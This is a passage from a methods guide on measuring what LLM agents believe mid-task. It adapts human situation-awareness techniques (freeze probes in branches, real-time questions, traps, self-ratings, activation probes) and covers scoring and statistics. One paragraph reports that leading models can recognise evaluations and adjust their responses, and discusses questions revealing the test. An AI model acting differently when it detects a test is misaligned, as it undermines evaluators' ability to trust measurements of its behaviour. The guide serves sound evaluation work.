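| Yes/no | Is billing running on old? | Easy to score; with some models, the tester can also read the probability of each answer | Guessing gets half of them right; the question suggests a possibility |
| Free text | What is the status of billing on old? | Gives the agent nothing to agree with | Harder to score; answers can be vague |
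| Structured map | List each service with its server and status. | Covers many facts at once; reveals contradictions | Tells the agent which facts to consider; a formatting mistake can look like a false belief |

A short list of choices is a compromise. In SACRI, a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms that also appears in Garland and Endsley, operators say whether a level or other reading will increase, stay the same or decrease over the next few minutes. Whatever the format, Endsley's advice to encourage guessing is useful for agents too, because an agent that replies "I can't be sure" may still have a value that it would have acted on.

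Pauses can come at fixed steps, at random steps or in response to an event. Fixed steps make runs easy to compare, but agents may reach the same step at different stages of the task. Random steps give a fair picture of the whole run but often miss short-lived errors. Suppose a fact changes at step 45 of a 60-step run and the agent discovers this five steps later. One random pause has about an 8 percent chance of falling within those five steps, and three have about a 23 percent chance. Pausing when the fact changes will always catch the stale belief.

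Event-triggered freezes are risky with human participants, who learn to expect them. An agent questioned in a branch cannot learn this, but the choice of event can still bias the results. Salmon and colleagues describe the "St Peter Technique", which questions soldiers who have just "died" in an infantry exercise. These may be the soldiers who had the poorest awareness. Similarly, a tester who questions agents only after something has gone wrong will underestimate how accurate they usually are. Testers can address this by using both kinds of pause and reporting their results separately.

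Finally, the tester can put one or several queries in each branch. With one, no question can influence the answer to another, but asking 12 queries at five pauses, eight times each, takes 480 branches. If each transcript is 100,000 tokens long, the model has to process 48 million tokens, although reusing the computation for the shared transcript can greatly reduce the work. Putting all 12 queries in one branch reduces the number of branches to 40. The tester should then shuffle the order of the queries and also ask some of them in separate branches, to see whether the answers differ.

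### What can go wrong and how to detect it

An agent may answer yes to a question such as "Is billing running on old?" because the model tends to agree. To detect this, the tester can ask the opposite question, "Is billing stopped on old?", in other branches from the same save. Suppose the agent says yes to the first question 80 percent of the time and to the second 60 percent. If its answers were consistent, the two rates would add up to 100 percent, so the extra 40 points come from a tendency to say yes.

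*Seeing Isn't Believing* instead asks the model each yes/no question with an empty history, measures its bias towards yes, and subtracts that bias from the result with the real history. This assumes that the question's wording has the same influence in both cases. A matched run in which the stop command succeeded is a more direct check, because the correct answer to the first question is then no.

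A second problem is that the agent may work out the state only because someone asked. In the migration example, the command to stop the billing service failed at step 41. An agent that overlooked the error may find it when asked about billing, and correctly answer that the service is still running. Without the question, it might have started a second copy on north. The sign of this problem is that the agent answers correctly but its actions don't fit its answers.

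As a control, the tester continues another set of branches from the same save without asking the question. Suppose the agent answers correctly in 90 of 100 questioned branches but starts the second copy in 50 of 100 unquestioned ones. Many of the correct answers then contain information the agent would not have acted on if it hadn't been asked. It might have failed to notice the error, or known about it and ignored it. To help separate these possibilities, the tester can have the agent answer the question in a third set of branches and then continue. If the agent deals with the old copy first in nearly all of these, the question probably brought the error to its attention.

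Questions left in the original run can change what the agent does next. Two experiments that deliberately added beliefs to the run suggest how. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), agents play a game in which some players are secretly werewolves. The side trying to find the werewolves won more often when the agents had an explicit record of each player's likely role, though the paper does not establish whether the record's content or the change in the prompt caused this. *Seeing Isn't Believing* had agents predict the result of each action, compare the prediction with what happened and write down an updated belief. On one set of simulated science tasks, this raised the success rate of DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, from 47 to 55 percent. A single question would probably have a smaller effect, but it could still make an agent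 look more careful than it normally is.

Endsley suggests running half of the trials without freezes as a precaution. For agents, the tester can compare runs with no questions, runs with questions only in branches, and runs with the questions left in. The first two groups should perform equally well. If they don't, something may be leaking out of the branches, perhaps through a memory file or a shared server. The tester needs about 350 runs per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in success from 70 to 60 percent. Comparing the saved transcript, memory files and environment before and after each branch takes much less work and should catch most leaks directly.

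The last problem is that questions can reveal the test to the agent. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, leading models can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their responses. If the questions stay in the run, a series of them soon looks like an exam, and the agent may start checking facts more often or mention an evaluation in its reasoning. The tester can measure this effect by starting three branches from one saved state, inserting zero, three and ten earlier questions with their answers, and asking the same final question in each branch. The inserted questions should concern other facts, so that they don't help with the final answer.

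Branching avoids the build-up, but even one abrupt question in the middle of a server migration may look like a test. Human factors researchers sometimes have a confederate ask the question as part of the scenario. An agent could receive a message from a colleague: "I'm about to tell the database team. Which database does billing use?" If the agent answers this differently from a plain query at the same saved state, the wording is affecting the result. The colleague's message also gives the agent a practical reason to answer correctly, so a difference would not prove that it had recognised the test. Telling the agent openly, in a third version, that the question is part of an evaluation would help show how much that knowledge matters.

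## Scoring the answers

At the end of a test, the tester has a list of answers and the true value for each. The simplest score is the percentage of correct answers, but a single percentage can hide a serious weakness.

In an invented set of results for the migration example, an agent does the migration in 40 runs. The tester pauses each run three times and asks six yes/no queries per pause: two about facts that have not changed since the agent saw them, two about facts the agent changed itself, and two about facts an announced event changed. This gives 18 answers per run and 720 in total. Silent changes need a separate score because the best possible answer about them is a probability.

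| Kind of fact | Correct answers | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since seen | 228 of 240 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Changed by the agent | 168 of 240 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Changed by an announced event | 108 of 240 | 45% | −0.10 |
| All | 504 of 720 | 70% | 0.40 |

The overall 70 percent does not show that the agent is nearly always right about unchanged facts but right no more than half the time after an announced event.

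### Correcting for chance

Guessing gets about half of all yes/no queries right, so the last column rescales accuracy to make guessing worth 0 and a perfect record worth 1:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{0.5}.$$

For queries with $k$ equally likely options, $1/k$ replaces the first 0.5 and $1 - 1/k$ replaces the second. An accuracy of 45 percent on four-option queries gives a score of 0.27, which is better than guessing.

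The formula assumes that "yes" is the right answer to half of the queries. If "no" were right 70 percent of the time, an agent that always said no would score 70 percent without knowing anything. The tester should split the queries evenly between the two answers and report accuracy separately for each. *Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity*, a study of 22 firefighters, does this for true and false statements about a simulated scene. The firefighters accepted 68.2 percent of the true statements and rejected 67.5 percent of the false ones, so as a group they did not lean towards either answer.

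An agent with no information should get about half of the answers right, so a score below that needs an explanation. The likely cause is a stale belief. For example, an agent that missed the notice about north's firewall will wrongly say that the open profile is still active. If the event reversed every right answer in the group, an agent that always relied on old values would score zero.

On yes-or-no queries, an accuracy of 45 percent could come from an agent that accounted for the event in 45 percent of its answers and gave the old answer in the rest, or from one that accounted for it in 25 percent, gave the old answer in 35 percent and guessed in the remaining 40 percent. Matched runs without the event help to tell these apart, because the old answers are correct there and only guesses produce errors. Queries with more options also help. With four options, about a third of random errors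 would match the old value, while nearly all errors from stale beliefs would. Before trying either method, the tester should check the answer key, since a key with yes and no swapped also produces scores below chance.

### How much 720 answers are worth

If the 720 answers were independent, the 95 percent margin of error around the overall accuracy would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{720}} \approx 3.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

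But answers from one run tend to go right or wrong together. If compaction drops the first 20 steps of a transcript, for example, the agent may get several of its 18 answers wrong for that one reason. The intra-run correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from differences between runs. It determines the design effect, the factor by which grouping reduces the effective number of answers:

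$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m - 1),$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per run. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the same formula for students taught in groups, and reports that most such correlations are between 0 and 0.20. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 18 answers per run, the design effect is 2.7. The 720 answers are then worth about 267 independent ones, and the margin grows to 5.5 points.

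The 45 percent accuracy after announced events is based on six answers per run. The same correlation gives a design effect of 1.5 and a margin of error of 7.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 37 to 53 percent. The agent is clearly much less accurate on these facts than on unchanged ones, but the results do not show that it is worse than guessing.

The size of this correction varies a lot between tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that adjusting for grouped questions multiplied the standard errors on three language-model benchmarks by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. In the migration example, the factor is 1.64, the square root of the design effect. Many published results omit the adjustment or get it wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing which found that standard errors from typical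 evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small.

A tester can estimate $\rho$ from the data. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) shows how to separate variation between tasks from variation between repeated trials of one task, and the same method works for runs and the answers within them. However, it is simpler to resample whole runs, which takes the correlation into account without a formula:

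1. Draw 40 runs at random from the original 40, putting each one back after drawing it. Some runs will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all 18 answers from each run drawn, and calculate every score of interest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. For each score, report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

*Computation, Not Memory* calculates all its intervals this way, with 2,000 to 10,000 resamples. It also runs the conditions it compares on the same random seeds, takes the difference within each matched pair of episodes, and resamples the seeds. Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise. If two agents' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across the shared seeds, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them.

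The design effect also shows why adding runs helps more than asking more questions in each run. With $\rho = 0.1$, doubling the pauses to six raises the effective number of answers from 267 to 320, while doubling the runs to 80 raises it to 533. The original 40 runs could not yield more than 400 effective answers, however many questions were asked. Forty runs is also a little low for the usual corrections for grouped data. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites guidance that these corrections understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against using standard margins of error, like the ones above, with fewer than a few hundred data points.

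Repeated answers to one query from the same saved state are even less independent, so the tester should first average them into one score. Miller calculates that when questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance of the overall score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against making the answers more uniform by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, because this changes the behaviour under test.

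Resampling runs of one migration only shows how precisely the tester has measured the agent on that migration. To draw conclusions about migrations in general, the tester needs many different ones, and should resample the migrations first and then the runs within each. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) used a two-stage method like this for conversations between models, resampling the pairings and then the conversations. In one comparison, the resulting intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as those calculated by treating every conversation as independent.

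### When the right answer is a probability

An agent without tools cannot know the current value after a silent change, so the tester can ask how likely it is that billing's settings still name db1, rather than which database they name. If the settings have a 1 percent chance of changing at each step and never change back, an agent that read them 36 steps ago should answer about 0.70.

The standard way to grade such answers is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the truth. The truth counts as 1 if the settings still name db1 and 0 if they don't. A perfect score is 0, and an agent that always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

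If the fact has a 30 percent chance of having changed, an agent that reports 0.70 can expect a score of

$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.70)^2 + 0.3 \times (0 - 0.70)^2 = 0.21.$$

An agent that reports 0.99 can expect 0.294, which is worse than always saying 0.5, even though db1 is still the most likely value. No other report has a better expected score than 0.70. In general, when the correct probability is $p$ and the agent reports $r$, the expected score is

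$$p(1 - p) + (r - p)^2.$$

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the situation, so even an ideal reasoner's score would include it. The second term measures how far the agent's belief is from the ideal belief.

Individual scores are noisy. Whenever the database has changed, the agent that reasonably said 0.70 scores 0.49. A tester using outcomes alone needs about 80 independent runs to have an 80 percent chance of telling the agent that says 0.70 from the one that says 0.99. A tester who wrote the simulator and knows $p$ can avoid this noise by calculating $(r - p)^2$ directly. That comparison is fair only if the agent knows, or can work out, roughly how often such settings change.

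The facts must also change in the test as often as $p$ implies. If the tester always pauses just after a change, the agent that answers 0.70 will look badly overconfident, so the tester should pause at random or fixed times when scoring probabilities.

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are correct. To check this, the tester groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Comparing only the overall averages can hide miscalibration. The firefighters' average confidence, 47.2, was close to their average awareness score, 46.4, but the averages would also be close if half of them were overconfident and the other half equally underconfident.

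Calibration does not measure how informative the answers are. Suppose half of the facts have a 10 percent chance of having changed and the other half have a 50 percent chance. An agent that gives every fact a 0.7 probability of being unchanged is calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. An agent that gives 0.9 for the more stable facts and 0.5 for the others is also calibrated, but has a better expected score of 0.17 because it distinguishes between the two groups.

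Confidence is not a reliable measure of accuracy. Some tests for people, such as the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA), record both. Moens and colleagues describe a study in which people who rated their own awareness highly were more confident in their QUASA answers but less accurate.

### Confidence and hidden state in BeliefAct

Language models are often reasonably well calibrated on general knowledge. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which proposes keeping an agent's beliefs in a separate program, cites work showing this for large models but notes that those results are about individual questions. An agent has to keep its probabilities accurate as the hidden state changes and new evidence comes in.

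In *Grounded in Imagination*, Li, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent keeps an accurate picture of what it cannot see. They used BeliefAct, a system in which a language model controls a simulated household robot. The model writes its own questions about what it cannot see, such as "Which storage spot loses items while unobserved?", and gives several possible answers with probabilities, which it revises after each action. The model was Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low reasoning setting. For six kinds of task, the researchers used fixed rules to match the model's free-text answers to the simulator's hidden state.

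The table shows how often the model's top answer was wrong when it gave that answer a probability of at least 0.8, counting only the rounds after the first relevant evidence. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on no more than about 20 percent of these answers. The Brier scores also include the rounds before that evidence.

| What the robot had to work out | High-confidence answers that were wrong | Brier score | Score for uniform guessing |
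|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule divides the foods into two groups | 56.5% (113 of 200) | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Which meal the foods belong to | 23.5% (180 of 767) | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Which foods an unseen helper delivers | 65.9% (54 of 82) | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| Which of three storage spots loses items | 0% (0 of 134) | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| What a visitor does with the foods | 65.2% (45 of 69) | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| What prompts a housemate to move things | 32.2% (66 of 205) | 0.90 | 0.75 |

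These Brier scores use the original version for several options, which sums the squared errors over all the options and ranges from 0 to 2, so they are not comparable with the 0.21 and 0.294 above. Uniform guessing among $k$ options scores $1 - 1/k$.

On four of the six tasks, the model's probabilities were worse than an even spread. In one episode, it gave a probability of 0.95 to the idea that the rule separated baked foods from the rest. It considered another grouping, which was correct, only after it had placed every food and the task still had not ended.

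The model can assign probability only to answers it suggests, which is part of the problem. In the helper task, the right answer was among its suggestions in only 26.1 percent of the rounds before the evidence arrived. But this can't fully explain the errors, because the corresponding figure in the food-dividing task was 92.3 percent, and more than half of the model's high-confidence answers there were still wrong.

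The counts in the table also overstate the amount of evidence. A wrong belief that lasts 20 rounds counts 20 times, and the 69 answers about the visitor come from at most 11 episodes. Even the perfect record on storage spots is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 134 answers come from at most 29 episodes. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error, takes 299 independent trials without a failure. A model that became confidently wrong in one episode in ten would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 29 episodes.

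The probabilities were still useful. In the 56 episodes with scorable rounds both before and after the first evidence, the average probability on the true answer rose from 0.25 to 0.40, and the share of top answers that were correct rose from 21 to 44 percent. On tasks where things changed, the model needed 44.1 rounds when it gave probabilities and 49.8 when it only ranked its answers. A tester could reasonably use such probabilities to see which answer the agent favours, but should not read 0.8 as an 80 percent chance of being right.

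### Scores by level

Researchers studying people find more of the differences they look for when they score each level or query separately. Scores can also differ considerably between levels. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, participants in a neutral mood scored 88 percent on Level 1 and 65 percent on Level 2, while happy participants scored 70 and 40 percent.

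Suppose the migration agent's 240 answers about announced events include 80 at each level, with 50 correct at Level 1 (63 percent), 34 at Level 2 (43 percent) and 24 at Level 3 (30 percent). These invented figures add up to the same 108 correct answers. The Level 3 accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the agent is worse than guessing at that level. This pattern is consistent with an agent that often registers a notice but keeps its old forecasts because it does not work out the consequences.

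Three levels and three kinds of fact give nine scores, and the lowest may be low by chance. A tester who singles out one score should correct for the number of comparisons. The Level 3 result still holds after this correction. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, provides such corrections as well as standard errors for grouped answers.

Separate scores are also noisier, since each rests on fewer answers. When Smith and colleagues tried to predict awareness from brain activity, eye movements and other signals, they explained 36 percent of the variation in the total score but only 14, 0 and 26 percent at Levels 1, 2 and 3. One likely reason is that the total covered 18 questions and each level only six.

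### Weighting by importance

Some mistakes matter much more than others. In the migration example, an agent that does not realise the clean-up job will delete the only backup of billing's settings could lose data, while one that has forgotten how long a copy takes may only cause a delay. An agent that gets only the clean-up job wrong is right about 11 of the 12 facts, an accuracy of 92 percent. If the clean-up job has a weight of 5 and every other fact has a weight of 1, the agent's score falls to 11 out of 16, or 69 percent.

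The tester should choose the weights before seeing any results, based on how much harm a wrong belief could do, and report the unweighted score too. The tester should also try a few other reasonable sets of weights. If the ranking of two agents depends on whether the clean-up job counts three times or five times as much, the test has not shown which agent is better. Weighting also makes the score less precise. With these weights, the twelve queries give only about as much precision as seven equally weighted ones.

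### Accuracy over time since last seen

If the tester has recorded when the agent last saw each fact, they can easily plot accuracy against how long ago that was. The plot needs a separate line for each kind of fact. For unchanged facts, a decline suggests that the agent is losing information or failing to find it, and a sudden drop at compaction suggests that the summary left something out.

When a fact can change without the agent seeing it, the agent's answers become less accurate over time even if its memory is perfect. If the fact has a 1 percent chance of changing at each step, the last value seen is still correct about 90 percent of the time after 10 steps but only 61 percent after 50. An agent whose accuracy falls at this rate hasn't forgotten anything, so a better test is whether its confidence falls too. If it still reports 0.99 confidence after 50 steps, it is treating an old reading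 as a current one.

Facts seen early in a task may also be easier or harder than facts seen late. In the migration example, comparing billing's port with the firewall notice would mix the effect of time with any difference in difficulty between a port number and a notice. To avoid this, the tester can ask about the same fact at several pauses or vary when it first appears.

### Reporting a total

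A total score depends on the mix of queries as well as on the agent. If the tester had asked 480 queries about unchanged facts and 120 about each of the other two kinds, the same agent would have scored 82.5 percent instead of 70. Totals from two tests can therefore be compared only if the mix is the same, and even then two agents with the same total may have opposite weaknesses. A tester who reports a total should also give the number of queries of each kind and level, with the accuracy and margin of error for each.

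## Measures that do not stop the agent

A tester who controls the harness can easily question an agent in a branch, so alternatives to the freeze probe matter less for agents than for people. They are still needed when the agent is working on a live system that nobody can copy, when the tester has only the agent's logs, or when a question might prompt the agent to work out something it would otherwise have missed.

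### Questions while the work continues

In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tried several measures, including SPAM and SAGAT, on twelve air traffic control instructors. For SPAM, the controller's phone line rang during a simulation. When the controller picked up, the experimenter asked a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and timed the reply. The radar display stayed visible. Controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and about 4 more to answer.

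Controllers can look at the display, so most of their answers are right and accuracy is not very informative. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, cite an experiment in which experienced drivers answered more accurately than novices when the screen went black, but no more accurately when the last image stayed up. SPAM therefore relies mainly on response time. A controller with a good picture can answer quickly because they either remember the answer or know where to find it. For example, they don't need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if they can find it at a glance. The timer starts only after the controller picks up, so response time doesn't include time spent finishing another task first.

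Timing answers to questions asked during the task does not fully separate awareness from workload. Jones and Endsley (2004), in *Use of Real-Time Probes for Measuring Situation Awareness*, found that such questions correlated weakly with SAGAT scores but also with workload, so a slow answer may come from a busy operator rather than a confused one. In the experiment by Durso and colleagues, controllers who were slower to answer questions about the future left more work undone, but response time explained only about 12 percent of the variation, and with twelve people the result was not significant by the usual standard. In Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, SPAM detected expected differences less often than SAGAT. Its average correlation with performance was 0.41, but that average leaves out non-significant results, the practice that Bakdash and colleagues criticised.

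Response time in seconds is a poor measure for an agent because it depends on how busy the servers are. The closest counterparts are the number of tokens the agent generates and the number of look-ups it makes before answering. In the migration example, a colleague could message the agent while it works to ask which port billing uses. An agent that replies "8081" straight away already has the fact. One that opens billing's settings first doesn't have the fact but knows where to find it. One that searches several folders before finding the file has a poorer picture of the system.

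An agent can make too few look-ups as well as too many. If the colleague asks which database billing uses, an agent that immediately answers "db1" without looking is wrong, because someone has changed the setting. The best response is to look once, at the right file. The tester should therefore decide in advance how many look-ups each question needs, and count both extra and missing ones. Token counts also need a baseline, since some models write much more than others. One option is to ask the same agent a similar question about something in its latest output, and subtract the tokens it uses for that.

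This version for agents is only analogous to SPAM and lacks SPAM's record of testing on people. The question also stays in the transcript, where it can influence later steps. The method works best when finding information matters more than remembering it, and when questions from colleagues are a normal part of the job.

### What the agent looks at

Researchers sometimes track eye movements to see what people attend to. Linkov and Vanžura recommend this for remote drivers on public roads, where nobody can freeze the traffic. An agent's tool calls provide similar information, and the harness usually records them already.

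*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the tool calls of agents playing Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last over 300 turns. Each agent has 76 tools and sees only what it asks for. It will not find out that a rival is close to winning unless it calls the tool that reports progress towards victory. A written guide advised every agent to call this tool every 20 turns.

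The Proactive Monitoring Rate (PMR) is the share of an agent's calls that it spends on keeping track of the wider game:

$$\text{PMR} = \frac{\text{strategic monitoring calls}}{\text{all calls except infrastructure calls}}.$$

Infrastructure calls include ending a turn. In a pilot sample of 23 games, the rate ranged from 0.96 to 2.13 percent across four model families. Agents checked progress towards victory only once every 30 to 75 turns. They lost 20 games, and in all 20 the tool for checking progress would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In 8 of these games, the agent did not call the tool during the last 20 turns. This happened in 3 of 6 defeats for Claude Opus 4.6, 1 of 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4 of 8 for GPT-5.4 and 0 of 1 for Kimi-K2.5. There are too few defeats to rank the models.

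The PMR is hard to interpret by itself because an agent can follow the guide's monitoring advice and still have a low rate. The guide recommended three monitoring calls every 20 turns. An agent that did exactly this, and made 15 calls per turn in total, would have a PMR of 3 in 300, or 1 percent. The interval between checks is more informative.

The long intervals could also explain the missed warnings. An agent that checks every 30 turns will miss a randomly placed 20-turn window a third of the time, and one that checks every 75 turns will miss it 73 percent of the time. The observed miss rate of 40 percent lies between these figures, so there is no sign that the agents checked more often when in danger. Andrews and colleagues also found that monitoring did not increase towards the end of the game. With only 20 defeats, though, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 61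 percent.

More checking might not have changed the results, because the agent did check in the other 12 defeats and still lost. The experiment also had no simple scripted player for comparison, and newer models have since replaced those it tested. Each game cost $31 to $229 in fees and took 2 to 8 hours.

Plans can't replace tool calls as evidence of what an agent did, because the agent may not follow its plans. Andrews and colleagues found entries in their agents' diaries, such as "Check victory progress", that the agent did not act on within the next ten turns.

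In the migration example, the log is most useful for checking whether the agent looked at a fact again before relying on it. For billing's database, the tester can check whether the agent reopened the settings file between the colleague's change and its first action that used the setting. If it did, it had the new value available but may still have misunderstood it. If it didn't, it was relying on an old reading, which might still have been correct in another run. Tool calls are therefore better evidence of what an agent could have known than of what it believed. Their main advantage is that a tester can analyse them in long runs and real deployments, even after the work is over.

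### Actions that reveal a wrong picture

A tester can also set a trap, a situation in which an agent with a wrong picture will probably do something that a well-informed agent would not. In the migration example, the tester could tell the agent to start billing on its new server and see whether the agent first deals with the copy still running on the old one.

Durso and colleagues had people playing pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions incorrectly or fail to follow them, while observers timed how long the controllers took to correct each mistake. The controllers noticed about half of the errors. Those who noticed more when working alone did not notice more when working with a colleague (correlation −0.18). Each session had five errors, but the experimenters had to drop one because of timing and recording problems. With twelve people and four scored errors per session, the measure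 was bound to be noisy.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested whether agents would repeat a finished step. A user guides the agent through a procurement project, then asks for a finished step again, with a new work order number. The agent should confirm that the step is done and book nothing. The researchers branched the run at each repeated request, kept the earlier history the same except for any change under test, and sampled eight replies for each version.

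They did this in a text setting, where the agent makes a booking by writing a reference line in its reply, and in a tool setting, where it calls a tool instead. The table shows how often two open-weight models booked the finished step again.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B, text | Qwen3-235B, tools | Qwen3.6-35B, text | Qwen3.6-35B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 21% | 9% | 47% | 2% |
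| A question about the step's status instead | 16% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| The request and an accurate checklist | 10% | 2% | 48% | 1% |
| The request and an instruction not to redo the step | 1% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| The request, with the agent's record of the booking erased | 79% | 13% | 91% | 3% |

The checklist and the erased record can serve as controls. If the trap measures what the agent knows, repeat bookings should be rare when a checklist shows the step is done and common when the record is gone. The larger model fit this pattern in the text setting, with repeat-booking rates of 10 percent with the checklist and 79 percent with the record erased. Zhang and colleagues examined 52 of its repeat bookings and found that 42 of the replies never mentioned that the step was done. The model checked that the step's prerequisites were complete and then repeated the booking.

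In the text setting, however, the checklist did not reduce the smaller model's repeat bookings. In 58 of the 103 that the researchers examined, the model wrote that the step was already done, then wrote the booking line anyway, so those replies are poor evidence of a false belief. With tools, the same model almost never booked a step twice, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its text results overstate how often the failure would occur elsewhere.

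In the tool setting, the smaller model's booking rate of 2 percent is weak evidence that it knew the step was done, because erasing the record raised the rate only to 3 percent. The larger model's rate rose only from 9 to 13 percent. Either the history contained other signs that the step was finished, or something besides knowledge kept the models from booking.

A trap also fails if the right action is debatable. A request with a new work order number could easily look like a new order, even if the user has said that each step happens only once. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had three separate sessions of Claude Fable 5 judge 94 requests under that rule. In 90 cases, at least two of the three read the request as referring to finished work. Human judges would have been a better check, since the question is what a user would mean.

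Traps are a good choice when the tester cares most about what the agent does, or when a direct question would alert it to the problem. They take a lot of work, and each one tests only a fact or two. They should run in a branch or sandbox, because an agent that falls for one may do real damage.

### Asking the agent to rate itself

The simplest measure is to ask people how aware they think they were. The usual questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, used a version with ten items, each rated from 1 to 7. Three items cover the demands of the situation ($D$), such as its complexity. Four cover the attention the person could supply ($S$), such as how well they concentrated, and three cover their understanding ($U$), such as how familiar the situation was. The score is

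$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S).$$

The score can range from −14 to 46. None of the items has a right answer, so someone who is wrong about everything can still score highly if the task seemed easy and familiar.

Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, which Linkov and Vanžura summarise, found that self-ratings do not correlate with objective measures such as SAGAT. Endsley concluded that self-ratings measure people's confidence in their own awareness. Wattearachchi and colleagues, however, found a correlation among 31 people guiding a simulated swarm of robots. In a study by Durso and colleagues, controllers who reported a better understanding of the situation left more work undone.

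An agent could fill in the same questionnaire, but it is unclear what an item such as "spare capacity" would mean for a language model. Asking how confident the agent is about a particular fact is more useful, because the tester can check whether the agent is right. The model in the BeliefAct household robot was often wrong when it was confident, so testers should not treat high confidence as a sign of accuracy.

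Self-ratings take almost no effort to collect. They are most useful alongside objective answers, where they help identify facts that the agent is confident about but has wrong. An agent that is sure of an outdated value has little reason to check it, and Endsley warned that being both confident and wrong may be especially dangerous in people.

### Reading the model's activations

The methods so far rely on what the agent writes or does. A tester with access to the model's internals can also look for a fact in its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a fact from these numbers:

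$$P(\text{billing is running}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + c).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and one point in the text, $w$ contains a weight for each number in the list, and $c$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The tester collects activations from many runs, labels them with the ground truth, chooses the weights that best fit some of the runs and tests the probe on the others. Separate test runs are essential because, with 5,000 numbers in each list and 720 examples, a probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly even if the labels are random.

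Early evidence that probes can recover hidden state came from board games. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board. They could then work out from its activations which discs were on which squares, but linear probes did poorly and they needed more complex ones. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes worked well if the labels were "current player's disc" and "opponent's disc" instead of "black" and "white". A probe can therefore fail because the tester chose the wrong labels, even if the activations contain the information.

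A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Activations carry traces of much of what the model has read, and later layers may not use some of them. In the migration example, a probe might correctly indicate that billing is still running on the old server just as the agent starts a second copy. The probe might also have learned to detect something related, such as a recent error message. To rule this out, the tester can include runs with errors unrelated to billing.

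Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by editing the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Li and colleagues changed the board position in an Othello model's activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

A probe can produce a reading at every step without adding anything to the transcript, so it cannot prompt the agent or reveal the test. But outsiders can use probes only on models whose weights are available. A probe also cannot detect a silent change, because the change does not affect the agent's activations.

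### Choosing a measure

If branching is possible, a freeze probe is still the most direct way to find out what an agent takes to be true. The other measures are most useful when branching is impossible or when the tester wants to know something else, such as whether the agent checks its facts unprompted.

| Measure | Best use | Main cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time questions | Testing whether the agent can find information quickly | Needs a baseline for each agent and an expected number of look-ups for each question | The question can change the run; a quick answer may be out of date |
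| Monitoring behaviour | Long runs and real deployments | Cheap if logs exist; new runs can be expensive | Shows what the agent retrieved, but not what it understood |
| Traps | Finding wrong beliefs that affect actions | Careful design and control runs for each trap | Covers few facts; an agent can take the wrong action despite a correct belief |
| Self-rating | Finding facts about which the agent is confident and wrong | Almost none, but needs objective answers for comparison | Measures confidence, which may have little to do with accuracy |
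| Linear probes | Following a fact at every step without asking | Access to activations and many labelled runs | The model may not use the information; the probe may detect a related fact instead |

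## Checking that the answers reflect what the agent acts on

An agent's answers to a freeze probe can disagree with what it does in a trap. In the procurement test by Zhang and colleagues, one model wrote that a step was already done and then booked it again. A correct answer about the hidden state may therefore have little connection to the agent's next action.

According to Salmon and colleagues, Endsley required that a measure of situation awareness capture only awareness, detect changes in it, and leave it unaltered. Branching meets the third requirement in the original run. The first is harder to meet because a question may bring out knowledge that the agent would not have used.

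### An agent that has to keep track of locks

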